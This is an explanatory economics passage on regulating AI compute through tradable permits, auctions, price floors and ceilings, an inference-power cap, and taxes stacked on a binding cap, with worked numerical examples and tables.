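A is the number of permits a company receives. Under grandfathering, H is the company's past use and γ is a fraction below 1, so a company that used 75 units receives 50 if γ is two-thirds. This favors incumbents and encourages everyone to use more compute before the baseline year. Under benchmarking, O is the company's output, B is the amount an efficient company needs for each unit of output, and C is an adjustment. Benchmarking suits steel, where output is measured in tons, but AI research has no comparable unit.

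An auction avoids both formulas and raises money, some of which Christoph would spend on building up auditing in countries that lack it. The usual argument for free permits is that companies will move abroad without them. But the European Union gave out too many when it launched its carbon market in 2005, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions the market covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent.

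Carbon markets often let companies bank unused permits for later years. Banking would be riskier for AI, because a FLOP becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If a developer saves permits for 10 units of compute and algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, those permits then allow as much progress as 60 units would have a year earlier. Regulators could make permits expire each December, or reduce the compute each permit allows at the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

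### Price floors, price ceilings and fees

When the number of permits is fixed, their price can swing widely. In the earlier example, developers would use 150 units without a rule, and the government wants them to use 100. A permit for one unit then costs $50 million on average, but $70 million if compute is more valuable than expected and $30 million if it is less valuable.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed a way to limit these swings. Companies trade permits, but they can also pay a fee to exceed them, and the government pays them for permits they don't use. If the fee is $60 million per unit and the government pays $40 million for each unused permit, the permit price will stay between those amounts, because nobody will pay more than the fee for a permit or sell one for less than the government pays.

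The table applies this mix to the two cases from the comparison of taxes and limits. Both benefit columns show the average gain over the fixed cap.

| Instrument | Units used if compute is less or more valuable | Benefit if harm rises smoothly | Benefit if harm rises sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 units | 100 or 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax of $50 million per unit | 80 or 120 | +$150 million | −$300 million |
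| 100 permits, floor of $40 million, ceiling of $60 million | 90 or 110 | +$137.5 million | +$25 million |

Weitzman's formula favors the tax in the smooth case and the limit in the sharp case. The mix does nearly as well as the tax in the smooth case and better than both in the sharp case, so a government that uses it loses less if it misjudges the harm. With a narrower gap between floor and ceiling, the mix would beat the tax in the smooth case too.

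The price ceiling is dangerous if the worry is a sudden catastrophe. A developer that thinks it is close to a decisive lead would pay $60 million per unit, and the government would have to let it continue. Calero's cap on single runs would help because no developer could pay to exceed it.

California's carbon market has a minimum auction price and a price ceiling, but governments have not adopted many of the more elaborate schemes that economists have designed. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010) study simpler price schedules in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, and find that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure about firms' costs overall, and flatter when the regulator can see that firms differ. Calero's progressive tax involves a similar trade-off. A steeply rising rate restrains a company whose demand for compute is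 unexpectedly high, but also makes a large company pay more than a small one for the same extra unit.

### A cap on inference

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes tradable permits to save energy and help academics and small companies compete, rather than to slow AI. Bornstein and Bedi would cap the power that companies use to answer customers' requests. They would leave training uncapped because they think a limit there would harm research. Efficient companies could sell spare permits to wasteful ones.

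In their model, a company chooses how much inference compute, x, to use. More compute reduces the model's errors, which are proportional to 1/x^k, but each unit costs a. Without permits, the company's best choice is:

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If each unit also requires a permit with price b, the choice becomes:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, for example, the company uses 10 units of compute if no permits are required and 7.1 if permits cost 0.01 each. The number of free permits it receives doesn't appear in the formula, so a company given 10 permits and a company given 5 both use 7.1 units. The first sells 2.9 permits and the second buys 2.1.

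In the model, companies use less compute when they have to pay more for it. But the model takes the permit price as given, so it doesn't show how much a particular national cap would reduce total compute use. And since a company's free permits grow with its output, the proposal may not fix the total. A cap on inference alone could even speed up AI development, since developers could move their spare chips to research.

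### Adding a tax to a binding cap

A cap is binding if developers would use more compute without it. In the formula above, a tax of t per unit adds a third term, making the sum a + b + t. If the cap is binding, total use is already fixed, so the sum must stay the same as before the tax, and the permit price has to fall by t.

Suppose three developers would use 75, 45 and 30 units of R&D compute in a year, and the government gives them 50, 30 and 20 tradable permits. For every $1 million added to the cost of a unit, the leader and the middle developer each use 0.3 fewer units, and the smallest uses 0.4 fewer. Permits then trade at $50 million, and the leader buys 10 from the smallest developer. The table shows what happens when the government adds a tax on the same compute.

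| Tax per unit | Permit price | Leader uses | Middle uses | Smallest uses | Total | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | $0 |
| $20 million | $30 million | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | $2.0 billion |
| $50 million | $0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | $5.0 billion |
| $70 million | $0 | 54 | 24 | 2 | 80 | $5.6 billion |

A $20 million tax doesn't change how much compute anyone uses. The leader pays $1.2 billion in tax but saves $200 million on the permits it buys, so it loses $1 billion. The middle developer loses $600 million. The smallest pays $200 million in tax and earns $200 million less from selling permits, so it loses $400 million. In effect, the government takes back $20 million for each permit it gave away. If it had auctioned the permits instead, the tax would raise $2 billion but reduce auction revenue by the same amount.

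The tax reduces compute only above $50 million, the original permit price. At $70 million, developers leave 20 permits unused, and the tax limits compute instead of the cap.

A smaller tax can still help if the cap turns out to be too high. If compute proves less valuable than expected and permits would otherwise cost $30 million, a $40 million tax cuts total use to 90 units. The excise on ozone-depleting chemicals may have worked this way in the early 1990s, when production was below the legal limit. A chip tax also applies to chips the permits don't cover, such as those used for inference, so it can reduce total computing even while the cap on R&D is binding.

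If only one region under a shared cap imposes the tax, activity can shift to other regions without reducing the total. From 2013, while still in the EU carbon market, Britain taxed the fuel its power stations burned. British coal power fell sharply, but polluters elsewhere in Europe could use the permits that British power stations no longer needed. Similarly, if California taxed training compute under a national cap, developers could move the work to Texas.

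### Concentrated permits, revenue and paperwork

Trading permits can concentrate compute with the developer the government most wants to restrain. In the example, the leading developer starts with half the permits and ends with 60 percent of the compute. This is efficient if the leader has the most valuable uses for it. But if the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, fixed allowances that nobody can sell are safer.

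The leader might also buy permits to keep them from a rival. The smallest developer values its last 10 permits at about $625 million, so the leader could offer slightly more and end that developer's research for the year. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might find that cheap. The government could limit each company's holdings, counting affiliates together, but a strict limit would prevent much of the trading that permits are supposed to allow.

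Auctions can make the government depend on continued AI development for revenue. If it auctions 100 permits in the example, it earns $5 billion a year. If it sells only 60, the smallest developer drops out, the price rises to $100 million per permit and revenue reaches $6 billion. Revenue falls if it sells fewer than 60. If it sold only 25 for safety reasons, it would earn about $4.2 billion, or $1.8 billion a year less than at 60. A legislature could make that loss easier to accept by spending auction money on one-time expenses and funding the regulator with annual fees.

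Combining instruments can also require separate measurements. Customs has to count chips for a chip tax, while auditors have to classify a developer's research jobs for a permit system. Calero's company cap and progressive tax are easier to combine because both use the same annual R&D total. Once auditors have that figure, the progressive tax requires little more than a table of rates.

A full permit exchange may not be worth building for a handful of developers. Trades would be rare, so a single purchase could set the price for everyone. An annual auction would be simpler to run. If Congress also wanted a chip tax, it could set up one chip register for both the tax collector and the licensing agency, so companies would report each purchase or rental only once.
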